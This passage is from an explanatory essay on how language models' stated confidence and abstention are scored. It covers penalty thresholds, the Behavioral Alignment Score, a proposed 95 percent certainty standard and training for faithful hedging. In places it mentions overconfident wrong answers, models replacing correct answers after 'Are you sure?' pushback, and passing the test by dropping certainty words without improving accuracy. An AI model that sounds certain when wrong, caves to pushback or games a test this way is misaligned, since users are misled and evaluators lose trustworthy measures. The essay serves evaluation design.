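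The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the new rule gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This shifts and shrinks the old scale without changing the best decision on each question. Four leading models abstained more often as the threshold t rose, but at 75 and 90 percent all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

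Other models have responded even less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above 99 percent confidence, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67 percent, well below the 91 percent needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. When the researchers treated its answers as abstentions wherever its stated confidence was below the threshold for that penalty, its average loss at penalties of 10 or more fell from 0.54 to 0.09, on a scale adjusted for penalty size.

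Models can also abstain on most questions whatever the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes.

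### Scoring confidence at every threshold

A model could have well-calibrated confidence and still fail these tests because it doesn't act on that confidence. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score, which avoids this problem by having the evaluator decide when the model abstains. The model answers every question and states its confidence. For every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, the evaluator counts the answer if the confidence is at or above the threshold and treats it as an abstention otherwise. The points are the same as in Kalai and colleagues' first version, averaged over all the thresholds.

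The average has a simple form. A right answer earns 1 point at every threshold up to s, so it earns s in total. A wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) at each of those thresholds, and adding up the losses gives

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.64 |
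| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 |

If a model states confidence s in an answer that has a true chance p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so the model can't raise its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that a single wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the score, because the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100 percent. The formula has no value at exactly 100 percent, so the evaluator has to substitute a lower confidence. Each such error adds 5.9 points to the loss if the substitute is 99.9 percent, and 12.8 if it is 99.9999 percent. For a model like Gemma 4, which claimed 100 percent on nearly every hard question in Kumaran's tests, that arbitrary choice would largely determine the result.

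The score reveals differences that the expected calibration error hides. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium got 19 and 20 percent right, and both had a calibration error of about 68 points. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with almost total confidence. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had never answered, but above zero on medical exam questions.

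Wu and colleagues used questions with known answers to estimate how accurate each model was at a given stated confidence, then adjusted its stated confidence accordingly. Llama's calibration error fell from 68 points to 1.5, and its score rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But a model that is right 19 percent of the time and gives every answer 19 percent confidence would also score 0.02. The correction made Llama's confidence match its accuracy on average, but did not make the confidence scores noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

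Threshold scoring tests whether a model acts on its confidence, while the Behavioral Alignment Score tests whether that confidence is accurate. Neither scores the confidence words that most readers see, such as "definitely".

### A worked example of a standard

An evaluator can adapt Kalai and colleagues' penalty to score confidence expressed in words. Suppose a developer promises that claims its model presents as certain are right at least 95 percent of the time. The evaluator gives 1 point for each certain claim that is right, subtracts 19 for each that is wrong, and gives nothing for hedged claims. The total is positive only if more than 95 percent of the certain claims are right. The table shows four invented models that each answer 1,000 questions.

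| Model | Certain claims | Right | Accuracy when certain | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 500 | 490 | 98% | +300 |
| Ivo | 100 | 100 | 100% | +100 |
| Jun | 800 | 740 | 92.5% | −400 |
| Kit | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Kit never sounds certain, so it breaks no promise, and it would pass a requirement based on accuracy alone just as a useful model would. On points, Kit ranks below both Hana and Ivo. Hana ranks above Ivo, whose perfect accuracy comes from saying "definitely" only 100 times.

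The 95 percent standard is a choice, and it is stricter than matching confident eyewitnesses, who are right about 85 percent of the time when every error is counted. A test also needs enough claims to show that a model didn't meet the standard by luck. If a model is right on 97 of 100 claims it states with certainty, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 92 percent. If it is right on 970 of 1,000, its true accuracy is very probably between 96 and 98 percent.

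"Definitely", "certainly", "without doubt" and "I'm sure" count as claims of certainty. "Almost certain" doesn't, because *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a scale on which it covers 90 to 100 percent, so a speaker could use it honestly and still fall below 95 percent accuracy. Unhedged statements do count, because Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on them even more than on strongly worded ones. If only explicit phrases counted, a developer could pass the test by training the model to stop saying "definitely" and changing nothing else. Since people disagree about what phrases mean, several raters should judge the wording.

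Wixted and Wells's pristine conditions were meant for witnesses viewing photo lineups, and some apply to language models better than others.

| Lineup research | Test of a model | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first lineup counts, with confidence recorded at once | The first answer in a new conversation counts, with the wording it contains | Yes |
| The officer doesn't know who the suspect is | The person grading accuracy doesn't see the wording, and those rating the wording don't know which answers are right | Yes |
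| Some lineups don't contain the culprit | Some questions have no right answer | Yes, in a different proportion |
| The officer warns that the culprit may be absent | The model gets no special instruction to hedge or abstain | No |
| Picks of known-innocent fillers don't count as errors | Every wrong answer counts | No |
| Each witness can take only one uncontaminated test | The evaluator repeats each question in fresh conversations | No |

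The rule about lineup fillers can't transfer to chatbots because nobody screens a chatbot's mistakes before the reader sees them. Warning witnesses is a good idea, but Moon found that adding a single line to a model's prompt can change almost everything, so a test that includes such a warning would not measure the model as people use it.

**The mix of questions.** The questions should be a random sample of what users ask. Deliberately choosing hard questions could make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident, as it did Fay. The evaluator can still report separate results for medicine, law and other subjects chosen in advance.

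A test's share of unanswerable questions, such as what year a team won a cup it never won, needs as much care as a lineup experiment's share of lineups without the culprit. Suppose a model sounds certain on 60 percent of ordinary questions and is right on 98 percent of those, and also sounds certain on 6 percent of unanswerable ones. If a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, about 97 percent of its certain answers are right and it passes. If half are unanswerable, just as half the lineups in a typical experiment lack the culprit, only 89 percent are right and it fails. Psychologists use half because it is convenient, but few users ask that many unanswerable questions.

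When a standard requires 95 percent accuracy, a few grading mistakes can decide whether a model meets it. Moon compared automatic graders with human labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1 percent of them, and a simple text-matching program agreed on 83.8 percent. The language model's 2.9 percent error rate is more than half the 5 percent the standard allows, so people should check a sample of its decisions and every claim stated as certain that it marks wrong.

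**Pushback.** First answers should decide whether the model passes, because feedback can distort later ones, as it does with witnesses. But chatbot users keep reading after the first answer, so the test also needs a second score. After each reply, the evaluator sends a scripted message such as "Are you sure?" or "Thanks, that's what I thought", whether or not the reply was right. If the model then confidently replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, that counts as an error in the second score. Publishing both scores would show how much less reliable the model becomes over an ordinary conversation.

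### Whether models can reach the bar

GPT-4o's confident answers come fairly close to 95 percent accuracy under easy conditions. In Rathi and colleagues' tests, 89 percent of its strongly worded English answers to exam questions were right, compared with 85 percent for the eyewitnesses. Small models fall much further short on open questions. Moon used software to release only the answers with an estimated chance of at least 90 percent of being right. The twelve small models then answered 4 percent of questions on average and got 89 percent of those right. These conditions were favourable, because the software had learned to estimate those chances from questions in the same set.

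Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model agreed with itself. They then trained the model to state, alongside its answer, how accurate it had been at that level of agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini. For the first three question sets, the model trained on other questions from the same set. For the last three, it trained on the first three sets combined, and also learned to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

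| Questions | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert multiple choice | 61 points | 5 points | 52% | 68% |
| School arithmetic | 75 points | 4 points | 53% | 76% |
| Trivia | 41 points | 8 points | 75% | 83% |
| Medicine (new) | 23 points | 15 points | 71% | 79% |
| Law (new) | 33 points | 15 points | 58% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 10 points | 13 points | 67% | 76% |

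The gains carried over only partly to new subjects. With an average error of 15 points in medicine and law, a claim made with 95 percent confidence can't be relied on to be right 95 percent of the time. Training the model to state its confidence as a number didn't reliably improve its choice between two questions, and training on the choice didn't improve its numbers. Llama 3.1 70B showed much the same pattern. Accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the extra computation went into sampling many answers per question during training, and the finished model needs only one.

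Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 to put a confidence number on each sentence. The main reward was for numbers that matched how consistently the model repeated a claim, with smaller rewards for accuracy and for following the format. The model also predicted how well its numbers matched. Among its better attempts, training most strongly reinforced those where this prediction was accurate. Another model then turned the numbers into hedged wording.

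Llama's average score across ten sets of questions rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 means that stated confidence perfectly matches internal confidence. Rewriting the stated confidence into words barely changed the scores. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to improve its hedging, scored 0.61. The training questions came from a single trivia set, yet the gains extended to mathematics and science, and training on three other sets worked almost as well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which lacks the self-prediction, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen3 8B only 0.51.

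These are large gains in faithful expression, but the drafted test measures accuracy. Llama got only 41 percent of the questions right after training, up from 31 percent. Its internal confidence also predicted correctness less well than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.26 against 0.20, although both improved on the original 0.33. Qwen3 8B showed the reverse, scoring 0.19 after this training and 0.26 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

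A developer could instead correct the model's confidence without changing the model itself, as Wu and colleagues did, which takes far fewer resources. In Moon's tests on one small model, at a threshold of 75 percent, the corrected confidence did better than never answering when the correction was fitted on 200 questions with known answers, but not when it was fitted on 100. The correction didn't always work when the subject changed. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure questions, the small models answered 29 percent of the questions at that threshold and did worse than if they had answered none.
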